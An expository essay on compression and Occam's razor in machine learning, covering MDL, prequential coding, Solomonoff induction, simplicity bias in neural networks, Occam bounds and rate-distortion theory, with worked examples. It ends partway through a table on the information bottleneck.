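Suppose a coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses. If the sender treats the coin as fair, each toss takes 1 bit and the sequence takes 1,000. If the sender uses a probability of 0.9 for heads, each head takes about 0.15 bits and each tail about 3.32, so the sequence takes about 469.

The receiver also has to know the 0.9. A thousand tosses only determine a coin's bias to within a few percentage points, so it is enough to choose from about √1,000, or 32, evenly spaced values. This takes 5 bits, whereas stating the exact number of heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1,000, would take about 10. In general, each adjustable number in a model takes about ½ log2 n bits to state for n observations, plus a small constant that the table leaves out.

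| Heads in 1,000 tosses | Fair coin | Data with fitted bias | Cost of the bias | Total with fitted bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1,000 | 469.0 | 5 | 474.0 |
| 510 | 1,000 | 999.7 | 5 | 1,004.7 |

If 510 of 1,000 tosses are heads, a bias of 0.51 fits the data better than 0.5. Some bias always fits better than 0.5 unless exactly half the tosses are heads. But using 0.51 shortens the encoded data by only 0.3 bits, and stating the parameter takes 5 bits, so MDL selects the fair coin. Including the parameter starts to shorten the total description at about 542 heads.

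Both sides have to agree on the code before the tosses, since otherwise "1" could stand for the whole sequence.

Models with the same number of parameters can differ in flexibility. Grünwald describes two formulas from psychology for how strong a stimulus feels, Stevens' y = ax^b and Fechner's y = a ln(x + b), each with two adjustable parameters and some added noise. In an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt, a computer generated many samples of four points from Fechner's formula. Stevens' formula fitted 67% of them better, even though it had not produced them. Modern versions of MDL therefore penalize a model more when it can fit more distinguishable patterns, so Stevens' formula gets the larger penalty.

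### Measuring a learner as it learns

Prequential coding, the scheme that Delétang and colleagues described for language models, sends no parameters. Its description length is the total number of bits needed to encode the answers, each using the prediction the learner made before training on it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) credits the principle to the statistician A. P. Dawid, who developed it in 1984.

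A simple learner for the coin uses Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). The first toss takes 1 bit. If it is a head, the probability of another rises to 2/3, so a second head takes 0.58 bits and a third 0.42. A thousand tosses with 900 heads take about 474 bits in total, whatever order they come in. With 510 heads, the total is about 1,004. These totals are almost the same as those in the table because, although nobody sends the bias, the learner needs extra bits for the early tosses, when its predictions are poor.

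The prequential total thus rewards learning quickly as well as ending up with a good model. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) describes it as the area under a curve that plots the loss on each prediction against the amount of data seen so far. It adds that a complete description of the data must include the learning algorithm. Laplace's rule can be stated in one line, but a learner with a lot of built-in knowledge could have a low prequential total and still need a very long description.

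Neural networks appear to compress data much better with prequential coding. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, used it to encode the labels of MNIST's 60,000 training pictures of handwritten digits. Sending the labels to a receiver who has the pictures but no idea what they show would take about 199,000 bits. With a network that learned as it went along, the labels took 4,100 bits, about 2% as many, and the network classified 99.5% of new pictures correctly. A two-part code that wrote out all the network's weights could easily have used more bits than it saved.

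In the coin example, the learner used about 5 bits more than the 469 it would have needed if it had known the best bias from the start. This difference is called the regret. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how much information a trained network contains. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the average regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, in a code suited to the weights that training tends to produce. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar subtraction but describes the result as a crude, non-rigorous estimate.

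Yang and colleagues also trained 540 image classifiers and found that regret correlated strongly (0.92) with the gap between performance on training data and on new data. Some correlation was to be expected, because each prequential prediction is about data the network has not yet trained on, so regret is itself a comparison between new data and old.

### The case for the razor

When two hypotheses fit the data equally well, MDL picks the one with the shorter description, which is a precise form of Occam's razor. Grünwald quotes a critic, G. Webb, who asked, "What good are simple models of a complex world?" Grünwald answers that the razor is a strategy for learning from limited data, so it can be clever or stupid but not true or false.

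His example is noisy data from an exponential curve, which no polynomial can match exactly. With few observations, a high-degree polynomial would fit the noise and predict badly, so a low-degree one is the better choice even though it is certainly wrong. As observations accumulate, MDL selects polynomials of increasing degree, which get closer to the true curve. The preference for simplicity helps here even though the true curve has no simple description as a polynomial.

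Counting short descriptions gives a good argument for considering only a small set of hypotheses when data are scarce. Fewer than 1,024 hypotheses can have descriptions shorter than 10 bits, so it would be surprising if one of them fitted a long run of data by luck. Some theorems about generalisation in machine learning rest on the same count. But the count holds for any code fixed before the data are seen, including one that gives its shortest descriptions to bizarre hypotheses.

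Grünwald's own results support this. If the data come from a Markov chain, in which each symbol depends only on the last few, two-part MDL will eventually identify the right chain with almost any fixed code for the candidates. A badly chosen code only delays this, though the delay may be impractically long.

In reply to the charge of arbitrariness, Grünwald says that modern MDL does not let people use any code they like. For a finite number of well-behaved families of models, it specifies the code, and writing the parameters differently makes no difference. He concedes that some arbitrariness returns when there are infinitely many families, because somebody has to decide how to group the hypotheses, and different groupings can lead to different conclusions from small samples.

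### What Solomonoff's guarantee assumes

Solomonoff's predictor favours short programs and converges on the right predictions for every computable source. This seems to support the stronger claim that favouring simplicity leads to the truth.

Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, restates this argument in Bayesian terms and concludes that it does not justify the razor. He argues that the supposed preference for simplicity is really an assumption of effectiveness, namely that the source of the data is computable.

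His 2026 chapter shows that the predictor succeeds because it gives some weight to every hypothesis in a class that includes all the computable ones. Its total extra log loss compared with the right hypothesis is at most log2(1/w), where w is that hypothesis's weight. Any positive weights will do. One could give half the total weight to a rule with a million-bit program and share out the rest, and the predictor would still converge. Sterkenburg cites a theorem that the predictors Solomonoff defined by program length are exactly those obtained by mixing this class of hypotheses with any computable set of weights, so program length is only one of many ways to describe them.

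The weights must add up to a finite total, so they cannot all be equal and must eventually become tiny along any infinite list of hypotheses. Every such predictor therefore favours some hypotheses over nearly all the others. A defender of Occam's razor could cite this, but the favoured hypotheses can be whichever ones somebody put at the top of the list, and the proof does not depend on their being simple.

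The assumption of computability is also open to question. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician M. J. Schervish, who remarked that, as far as anyone knew, nature did not share the computational limits of statisticians. A weaker claim is that the predictor does about as well as any method people could actually use. That claim faces an objection that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction.

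No method can meet both of Putnam's requirements, that it eventually detect every computable pattern and that a computer could carry it out. For any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence bit by bit by computing the predictor's next prediction and writing down the bit given the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. The predictor never gives the actual next bit more than a 50% chance. Yet the sequence is computable, because the predictor is, so another program could predict it perfectly.

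A sequence on which a learner fails can be very simple. Suppose we build one for Laplace's rule by always choosing the outcome it rates less likely, and choosing heads when there is a tie. The rule starts with a tie, so the first outcome is heads. It then gives heads the higher probability, so the second is tails. That restores the tie, and the sequence continues heads, tails, heads, tails for ever. Laplace's rule never predicts this obvious pattern better than chance. A more sophisticated learner would detect the pattern, but would fail on some other sequence.

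Solomonoff's predictor escapes Putnam's argument only because it is uncomputable. A computer can produce a series of approximations that converge to the predictor's probabilities, but nobody can tell how close the current approximation is. Anyone who stops at some point and predicts by a computable rule is using a computable predictor, so the universal guarantee no longer applies.

### Do large models approximate Solomonoff induction?

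Some researchers believe that Solomonoff induction explains the success of large language models. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) makes the claim in its title, and the Google DeepMind review calls modern sequence models perhaps the most practical approximation to Solomonoff induction so far.

The review's argument begins with a network that learns many tasks at once, for example by training on sequences from thousands of coins, each with its own bias. To predict well, the network must work out the bias of each new coin from the tosses so far, while its weights stay fixed. After 70 heads and 30 tails, it should give heads a probability of about 0.7. The best predictor for such training is a Bayesian mixture over all the coins. If the training data came from a rich enough variety of programs instead of coins, the best predictor would be a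 mixture over programs, much like Solomonoff's.

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reports that small-scale tests support part of this, with trained networks matching exact Bayesian predictions on some non-trivial sources. It notes that the match is exact only if the network is large enough and training finds the best solution. In one set of tests it cites, leading language models systematically violated a condition that exact Bayesian inference must satisfy.

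Sterkenburg doubts that "approximating Solomonoff induction" has a specific meaning, because for any computable predictor, including Laplace's rule, one can define a programming language and a limit on computing time under which it counts as an approximation. The idea also doesn't help an engineer choose between two systems, because Solomonoff's predictor has infinitely many versions, one for each language, and no practical approximation has the guarantee that made the ideal attractive. He recommends instead finding out which assumptions a learner makes and what kinds of data they suit. There is evidence that some networks are biased towards functions that a standard compressor can shorten, which he considers interesting but only a starting point for this analysis.

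His objection does not apply to the more specific findings. Experiments can test whether a network matches the Bayesian prediction for a stated set of sources, and the result is informative without reference to Solomonoff. The doubtful step is generalizing from those sources to a universal standard of simplicity.

### When simpler models serve science

If simplicity can't be proved better in general, its value has to depend on the case. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025), Dubova, Chandramouli, Grünwald and colleagues reviewed when simpler scientific models do better. They distinguish parsimony by constraints, where a model can fit few patterns of data, from parsimony by components, where it has few causes, variables or mechanisms. A model can have one kind without the other. Quantum electrodynamics has many theoretical components but makes extremely precise predictions, while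 a formula with a single adjustable number can trace almost any shape, including the outline of an elephant.

Constraints improve predictions when they are correct. Most untested drugs have no effect on a given disease, so it is sensible to assume at first that a new one has none. But that assumption would predict the side effects of aspirin poorly, because aspirin is known to act on the body in many ways. Dubova and colleagues find little evidence that complex models beat simple ones at predicting whether offenders will commit further crimes. Yet simple models can also lead researchers to see things that aren't there, as when some analyses of brain activity report oscillations where the activity is only changing slowly.

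Leaving out a relevant variable can reverse a conclusion. In an analysis of LEGO prices, sets for older children appeared more expensive, cheaper or no different, depending on which variables the model included, such as the number and weight of the pieces.

Models with too many parameters are traditionally expected to overfit, but very large models do not always do so. Dubova and colleagues show polynomials fitted to noisy data from a cubic curve. A straight line fits badly and a polynomial of degree 20 swings wildly, but polynomials of degree 3 and degree 1,000 both predict well. Countless polynomials of degree 1,000 pass through the points, and the fitting procedure happens to select a smooth one. The number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of how constrained the model and fitting procedure are together. It remains unclear how well such large models predict under entirely new conditions.

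People also want models they can understand and use. Short decision trees have helped doctors decide which accident victims to treat first. A more accurate model might be useless for this if nobody could follow it. But a simple model can mislead researchers who use it to guide further research. In a computer simulation of a scientific community whose models were all somewhat wrong, choosing experiments at random led to better models than choosing experiments to test the current models.

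Dubova and colleagues conclude that parsimony is not a universal guide and that scientists may do well to start with a complex model and simplify it later. One group of psychologists fitted a large machine-learning model to about 40 million moral judgements about whom a self-driving car should spare. They then used the model to find what their simpler theories had missed, and improved those theories.

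## Whether trained networks prefer simple functions

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on a standard collection of pictures, each belonging to a class such as "frog" or "truck", but gave the pictures random labels. The networks learned almost all of these labels, which they could do only by memorizing them. They then did badly on new pictures, as any learner would have. After training on the correct labels, the same networks classified new pictures well.

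Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, explain why this was a problem for the standard theory of learning. On that theory, a network generalises because it can compute, or can reach through training, only a limited range of functions. A learner with few functions to choose from is unlikely to fit thousands of examples by luck. But a network that can fit random labels evidently has a function available for almost any set of labels. Zhang and colleagues also found that accuracy on new pictures fell only a little when they switched off the usual precautions against overfitting, such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step.

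### Choosing among functions that fit

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example of the difficulty. An unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. It maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and the task is to predict where it maps 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers. Most people would guess that the function leaves every number unchanged, so 0 maps to 0. But the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19 also fits all three observations, and it maps 0 to 9.

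Training examples alone do not determine what a learner should predict for cases it has not seen. The "no free lunch" theorems show that, averaged over all possible functions, every learner does equally well on those cases. A learner that does better than chance on real problems must therefore have an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it choose one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well.

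Many researchers think that neural networks have a simplicity bias, an inductive bias towards functions that are simple by some stated measure. If they are right, training will probably end with a simple function when one fits the data, even though the network can also fit random labels. "Prefer" refers only to this tendency. The evidence for it comes from studies that use quite different measures of simplicity.

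### Evidence from random and trained networks

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, tested the idea on functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no output. The seven inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so a string of 128 bits describes the whole function, and there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. Mingard and colleagues scored each string by its Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low when a string keeps repeating earlier patterns. The program gzip uses the same kind of repetition to compress files.

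They first set an untrained network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of getting a particular function f fell roughly as 2^−K(f), where K(f) is its complexity score. The number of functions with a given complexity K grows as 2^K, so the two effects nearly cancelled, and the network was about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity.

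Mingard and colleagues tested whether this bias affects learning by weakening it. They drew the initial weights from a wider range, which in one type of network makes complex functions more likely. They trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance. The strongly biased networks made significantly fewer errors than the weakly biased ones when the correct function was simple, but both did poorly when it was very complex.

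Even in the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this bias did not outweigh the greater number of complex functions. For example, if the probability of a function with complexity K fell as 2^−0.9K instead of 2^−K, functions with a complexity of 100 would together be 512 times as likely as those with a complexity of 10.

This is better evidence than finding that a trained network computes a simple function, which could happen because few other functions fit the data. Here many other functions fit, and changing the bias changed the result. The bias was present before training, which suggests that training did not create it. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a related proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that, in wide networks, a disproportionately large share of the possible weight settings computes functions that a much narrower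 network could also compute. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that training may add biases of its own.

Experiments on photographs and handwritten digits required another measure of complexity, the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely the boundaries between a network's labels are packed. Widening the range of initial weights again made random networks more complex and trained networks less accurate on new images. These networks were too large for the full calculation, so the argument that the same mechanism is at work relies on the similarity of the results.

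Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, used trained networks to compress the labels of various datasets. The total size of the encoded labels, the compressed weights and the decoding program is an upper limit on the labels' Kolmogorov complexity, the paper's measure of simplicity. For most of the datasets, this total was well below the size of the plain list of labels. These real labels therefore have regularities that networks can capture, which random labels almost never have.

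They also arranged tables of data about airline delays and clicks as images, and gave them to networks designed for images. These networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones, so their bias was not only towards the patterns of natural images.

To test language models, Goldblum and colleagues devised small languages for generating number sequences, which let them measure each sequence's complexity directly. OpenAI's GPT-3 was exponentially more likely to produce simple sequences than complex ones, and larger versions favoured simplicity more. Language models with random weights, which had never seen any text, also favoured simple sequences. GPT-3's training on human writing, where 2, 4, 6, 8 appears more often than arbitrary numbers, may therefore not fully explain its preference.

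### Penalties on weights

A flexible model with a preference for simplicity need not be a neural network. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces the puzzling behaviour with polynomials. The fitting procedure minimises the errors plus a penalty on the coefficients:

penalty = Σ γ^j w_j², with γ greater than 1

Here w_j is the coefficient of x^j. If γ is 2, the penalty on a coefficient of a given size is 1,024 times as large for x^10 as for the constant term, so the procedure uses high powers only when they are needed to fit the data. Wilson shows that a polynomial of order 150 with such a penalty can fit pure noise perfectly and still describe structured data reasonably well.

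Wilson's polynomial example shows that a preference for simple solutions would be enough to explain what Zhang and colleagues saw. It cannot show that networks have this preference, because Wilson added the penalty to the polynomial by hand. For networks, Wilson relies on Kolmogorov complexity and uses the size of the stored model as an upper limit on it.

Weight decay also penalises large weights, but at first sight a small weight has nothing to do with a short program. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a connection for one kind of network. The weight norm is a measure of the overall size of the weights. For a function f of Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the smallest norm of any network that computes it is, in suitable units,

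minimum weight norm ≈ K(f) / log2 K(f)

The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The proof assumes that the network stores its weights to a fixed precision, so every weight is either zero or at least some minimum size. A small norm then means few non-zero weights. If there are a million of them, a program that reproduces the network must record the position of each one, which takes about 20 bits, or 20 million bits in total. Recording their values adds comparatively little. Musat also proves the converse, that a network can store a program about as efficiently in the pattern of its zero and non-zero weights.

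The theorem covers "looped" networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly and have unlimited memory. It describes the network with the smallest possible norm but does not show that training finds it. It also does not extend easily to random weights, which Mingard and colleagues used in their first test. As Musat's networks grow wider, independently drawn weights either almost never have a small norm or almost always give a network that outputs nothing.

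| Work | What counts as simple | How it is measured |
|---|---|---|
| Mingard and colleagues, yes-or-no functions | A table of outputs with repeated patterns | Lempel–Ziv complexity |
| Mingard and colleagues, images | Few boundaries between labels | Critical sample ratio |
| Goldblum and colleagues | A short program | Compressed size, or direct measurement in a small language |
| Wilson | A short program | Size of the stored model, as an upper limit |
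| Musat | A short program | Smallest weight norm, by proof |

These measures can disagree. A short program can generate the digits of π, but gzip compresses them no better than random digits. A function whose yes-or-no answers followed those digits would be simple when measured by program length and complex when measured by gzip. Networks favoured patterns over noise in all of the studies, but the results do not show that networks rank patterned functions by the length of their shortest programs.

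### When a more complicated rule pays for itself

A preference for simple functions can also cause a network to make mistakes. Most photographs of water birds have water in them, so a network can learn to sort water birds from land birds by the background. This shortcut fails on a photograph of a duck on a lawn.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use minimum description length to predict when a network will rely on such a shortcut. They give each possible model p a cost:

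cost = L(p) + N × (excess bits per example)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and N is the number of training examples. The excess is the average number of extra bits the model needs to encode each label, compared with a model that knows the true probabilities. The predicted choice is the model with the fewest total bits.

Suppose one model takes 200 more bits to describe than another but saves 0.05 bits per example. After 1,000 examples it has saved only 50 bits. After 200/0.05 = 4,000 examples it has saved all 200, and from then on it needs fewer bits in total.

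In the bird example there might be three models. The shortcut uses only the background. The robust model uses the shape of the bird, which works anywhere. The environment-specific model also uses details that reveal where someone took the picture, and what is usually true of birds there. With invented numbers, the costs might be:

| Model | L(p) in bits | Excess bits per example | Cost at 1,000 examples | Cost at 5,000 | Cost at 20,000 |
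|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 50 | 0.30 | **350** | 1,550 | 6,050 |
| Robust | 250 | 0.25 | 500 | **1,500** | 5,250 |
| Environment-specific | 1,250 | 0.15 | 1,400 | 2,000 | **4,250** |

The robust model compresses the data best when there are between 4,000 and 10,000 examples. With fewer, the network is expected to use the background, and with more, it is expected to start using local details that will lead to errors in a new place. More data from the same places could therefore make the network less reliable elsewhere.

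Marty and colleagues tested these predictions by training networks to classify coloured pictures of handwritten digits as 5 or more, or less than 5. In one version, the digit's shape always indicated the right answer, while its colour did so only 75% of the time. Colour was easier to learn, and networks trained on few examples relied on it. With more examples, they relied on shape instead.

In another version, shape gave the correct label 85% of the time. Red meant "5 or more" in half of the pictures and "less than 5" in the other half, so colour alone was useless. A watermark in the last column of pixels showed which half a picture came from, but a network could use it only by memorising 100 random patterns. Networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks with more data.

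Marty and colleagues tested which feature a network was using by shuffling one feature at a time among the test pictures and measuring how far accuracy fell. Across all their settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Making the colour less reliable made the networks switch to shape earlier, and adding watermark patterns delayed their switch away from shape. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch because it considers only models that use one type of feature at a time.

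The correlation is impressive, but it depends on how Marty and colleagues estimated L(p). They trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the excess loss until the network had finished learning. This is a form of prequential coding, under which a model is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. The experiment therefore shows that how quickly networks learn each feature separately predicts which one they will use when several are available. It does not show that the chosen model has the shortest program in any language defined independently of the network. Measuring L(p) also requires a lot of retraining, so they tested only small networks with two hidden layers.

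### Smaller files and simpler functions

If simplicity means a short description, one possible measure of it is the size of the stored network. A common way to reduce that size is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A network with a million weights takes up 16 million bits at 16 bits per weight, but only 4 million at 4 bits. Some language models restrict each weight to −1, 0 or 1, which needs about 1.6 bits per weight.

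Pruning removes weights or whole neurons, the units that make up a layer. Suppose an engineer deletes nine-tenths of the million weights. The file then stores only the 100,000 remaining values, but it must also record their positions. At 4 bits per value and 20 per position, the file takes 2.4 million bits. A better code for the positions would shorten it further.

Neither pruning nor quantisation necessarily makes a network's function simpler. One step in Musat's proof removes neurons whose incoming weights are all zero. The smaller network gives exactly the same output for every input, so the function has the same Kolmogorov complexity, even though the network is a shorter description of it. Quantisation usually changes some outputs, but the new function may not be simpler, because rounding can introduce exceptions that follow no obvious rule.

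File size is a poor way to compare the complexity of the functions two networks have learned, because it gives only an upper limit on that complexity. A network that has learned to imitate a random number generator might need a large file, even though the generator itself is a ten-line program.

### What a short description guarantees

An upper limit can still be useful. If a network fits its training data and has a short description, a theorem limits how badly it can do on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

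error on new data ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

Here L is the length of the model's description in bits, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. This bound, often called an Occam bound, assumes that the training examples and the new data are independent draws from the same source, and that the code used to describe models was fixed before anyone saw the examples.

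The proof divides the accepted risk, δ, among the models. For a single model chosen in advance, the chance that its training error is too low by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Each model gets a share of δ × 2^−L, so models with longer descriptions get smaller shares. In a prefix-free code, the shares add up to no more than δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to a model's share and solving for ε gives the square root in the formula.

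Suppose a network has 50,000 training examples in ten classes, a training error of 2% and a description of 4,000 bits. With δ at 1%, the square root is about 0.167, so the error on new pictures is at most 18.7%. This guarantee is useful because random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

For the network with a million 16-bit weights, L is 16 million and the square root is about 10.5. The theorem then bounds the error at about 1,055%, which is vacuous because no error can exceed 100%. Pruning and quantising the network to 2.4 million bits still gives a bound of about 410%. With this many examples, the square root stays below 1 only if the description is shorter than about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes.

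The bound does distinguish real labels from the random ones used by Zhang and colleagues. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes almost certainly needs at least about 166,000 bits to describe, because a shorter description would compress random data. Its bound is therefore vacuous, as it should be. A network trained on real labels can have a much shorter description.

The theorem has to be modified for language models, because their log loss has no maximum and the tokens in a text are not independent. Wilson reports that researchers have made these changes and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with billions of weights. "Non-vacuous" is a modest standard, since it only requires a bound better than uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so a proof that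 the loss on new text is below 15.6 bits would be non-vacuous. The actual loss could be far lower than the bound. The bound also does not apply to text from a different source or show whether the model's answers are true.

### From simple classes to simple models

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that explanations based on simplicity bias have changed what "simplicity" refers to, so the theorem that supported appeals to simplicity no longer applies. The standard theory applies simplicity to classes of models. Their example is a shopper predicting whether a mango is good from its colour and softness. The shopper could consider only rules that draw a straight line between good and bad mangoes, or could also allow curves of any shape. The class of straight lines is simpler in that it has a lower capacity, meaning it can fit fewer of the possible patterns of good and bad mangoes.

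According to a central theorem of statistical learning theory, training error is a reliable guide to error on new data for every model in a class at once, given enough examples, if and only if the class has finite capacity. The guarantee is stronger when the capacity is lower. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, uses results of this kind to justify giving up some fit for simplicity. The argument is that anyone who wants the guarantee has to accept a limit on the class's capacity, and it does not assume that the truth is simple.

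A simple class can contain complicated models. In the example with numbers from 0 to 18, the straight lines a₁x + a₀ and the cubics x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ each form a class of 361 functions. Choosing either class in advance would give a learner the same protection against overfitting, although each cubic looks more complicated than a line. Conversely, the curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but as a class they have infinite capacity.

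According to the new explanation, which is about individual models, a network has an enormous class of functions available and ends up with a simple one among those that fit the training data perfectly. The standard theorem cannot support this explanation. If a tenth of all labels are wrong at random, no model can have an error below 10% on new labels. A network that fits every training label has zero training error, so the gap between the two errors is at least 10 percentage points, however many training examples there are.

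Standard learning theory connects the capacity of a model class to good generalisation, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that does the same for the simplicity of an individual model. The simplicity of a single model also depends on the language used to describe it. They conclude that calling a smooth or low-norm function "simple" disguises a substantial assumption about the data as a familiar methodological principle.

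Sterkenburg and colleagues do not accept the Occam bound as a counterexample, even though L is the length of one particular model. They argue that every such bound presupposes a prior, and that the bound is tight only if this prior gives short descriptions to models that fit the data. People who use the bounds to explain generalisation must also assume that real datasets contain a great deal of structure, and that assumption needs justification. Sterkenburg and colleagues also point out that Wilson's theorem is essentially a version of an older method that trades fit for simplicity, so it may belong to the standard theory.

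This reply does not invalidate the bound, which holds for a network compressed to 4,000 bits in a code fixed beforehand, whether or not the world is simple. But, as with the earlier argument from counting short descriptions, the bound would apply equally to a bizarre function with a short codeword. It can explain why a compressed network's good results on the training data are not luck, but not why there is a function with a short codeword that fits photographs of birds.

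### Why the bias might suit real data

In the experiment with coloured digits, a simplicity bias led networks trained on few examples to rely on colour, which is a reason not to assume that the bias is useful. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify it but endorse none.

The most direct explanation of machine learning's success is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general assumption hard to accept. It would also be circular to infer the assumption from the success of machine learning and then use it to explain that success.

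Part of the simplicity may instead come from the people who build datasets. Researchers decide what to photograph, how to sort it into classes and which records to keep, and these choices may leave patterns that a simplicity-biased learner can find. This explanation is less convincing for language models, whose developers collect enormous amounts of text from the internet without organising it in this way.

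A more cautious approach is to justify the bias for one kind of data at a time. Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue that networks succeed on images because real images have particular statistical regularities that these networks are good at exploiting. Teney and colleagues (2025) report that the simplicity bias of a common type of network is nearly optimal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other tasks, such as learning from tables. This is compatible with Goldblum and colleagues' tests on tables, despite the apparent conflict, because a bias can beat chance on tables without being the best one for them. Justifying the bias case by case means giving up on a general principle, and some of the useful biases may not be towards simplicity.

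Ebtekar and colleagues ask what "low complexity" is relative to in Goldblum and colleagues' account, and point out that past success cannot justify a bias without assuming that the future will resemble the past. They propose a different general principle, which is to measure complexity relative to everything a learner already has access to. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, for example, but somebody who has memorised the play needs only the phrase "Text of Hamlet" to describe it. On this view, a learner should favour hypotheses that are easy to reach from what it already knows, whether or not they are simple in any absolute sense.

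They prove a guarantee for a version of Solomonoff's predictor that has access to this background information. Another predictor can beat this version only to the extent that the other predictor's code contains additional information about the data being predicted, up to a constant that depends on the reference computer. For example, a program containing next year's sports results would predict them better, but nobody could write that program today. The guarantee only compares predictors, so the predictions may still be inaccurate. This version is also uncomputable, like Solomonoff's original.

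According to Ebtekar and colleagues, the evidence that real networks approximate this ideal is preliminary. Buzaglo and colleagues' proof concerns narrow networks, which are related to short programs but not identical to them. Researchers don't yet know whether the bias extends to short programs in general, or how the usual training methods affect it.

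## Compression that discards information

Arithmetic coding and Kolmogorov complexity both require exact recovery of the original data. Most photographs and songs that people download use lossy compression, which discards some of the data. Rate-distortion theory, which also goes back to Shannon, gives the number of bits one can save by giving up a certain amount of detail.

### What a wrong bit is worth

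The theory starts from a source of data and a measure of loss, which is a number for how bad it is to receive x̂ when the sender had x. The rate is the number of bits sent per symbol. The distortion, D, is the average loss that the receiver will tolerate. The lowest possible rate is

R(D) = min I(X;X̂), over all ways of turning X into X̂ with an average loss of at most D

Here X̂ is the receiver's version of X, and I(X;X̂) is the mutual information between them. The sender should provide only as much information about X as is needed to keep the loss within the tolerated level.

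Suppose X is a series of fair coin tosses and the loss is the share of tosses that the receiver gets wrong. For D up to ½, the formula becomes

R(D) = 1 − H(D)

where H(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. If the receiver tolerates 11% wrong tosses, H(0.11) is 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50, so the sender needs only half a bit per toss. A thousand tosses take 500 bits instead of 1,000, and about 110 of them come out wrong.

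Simple methods do much worse than this. The sender could transmit every other toss and let the receiver guess the rest, which also takes half a bit per toss but gets a quarter of all the tosses wrong. It is better to divide the tosses into groups of three and send only the majority result of each group.

| Method | Bits per toss | Tosses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Send every toss | 1 | 0% |
| Send every other toss, guess the rest | 0.50 | 25% |
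| Send the majority of each three | 0.33 | 25% |
| Best possible code for 25% wrong | 0.19 | 25% |
| Best possible code for 11% wrong | 0.50 | 11% |
| Send nothing | 0 | 50% |

The best codes work on long blocks. For a thousand tosses, the sender and receiver agree in advance on a numbered list of sequences, and the sender transmits the number of the one closest to the actual result. Roughly 2^500 of the 2^1000 possible sequences differ from any given sequence in at most 110 tosses, so a well-spread list of about 2^500 sequences is just long enough to include one that close to every possible result. Identifying a sequence on that list takes about 500 bits.

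A different measure of loss gives a different answer for the same coin. If the receiver only wants to know how many of the thousand tosses were heads, 10 bits are enough to give the exact number. But a receiver who used those 10 bits to write out a full sequence would typically get about half the tosses wrong, which is no better than guessing.

Conklin gives the example of vervet monkeys, whose alarm calls sort predators into eagles, snakes and leopards. A call leaves out the animal's size and colour. A zoologist would need those details, but a monkey can choose which way to run without them.

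### Keeping what predicts a target

It is often hard to write down a measure of loss. Nobody has a formula for how much it matters if a summary of a news report leaves out a particular sentence. In 2000, Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed the information bottleneck, which replaces the measure of loss with a target that the compressed version should help predict. The method looks for the representation Z of an input X that minimises

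I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

The first term, I(X;Z), is the number of bits that Z keeps about the input, X. The objective penalizes these bits and rewards I(Z;Y), the number of bits that Z provides about the target, Y. The number β sets how many bits about X one bit about Y can offset.

Suppose X is a whole number from 1 to 8, with each value equally likely, and the target is whether X is odd or even. The table compares four representations of X.

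| What Z keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Total if β = 0.5 | Total if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number itself | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Odd or even | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | **−1** |
| 1–4 or 5–8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
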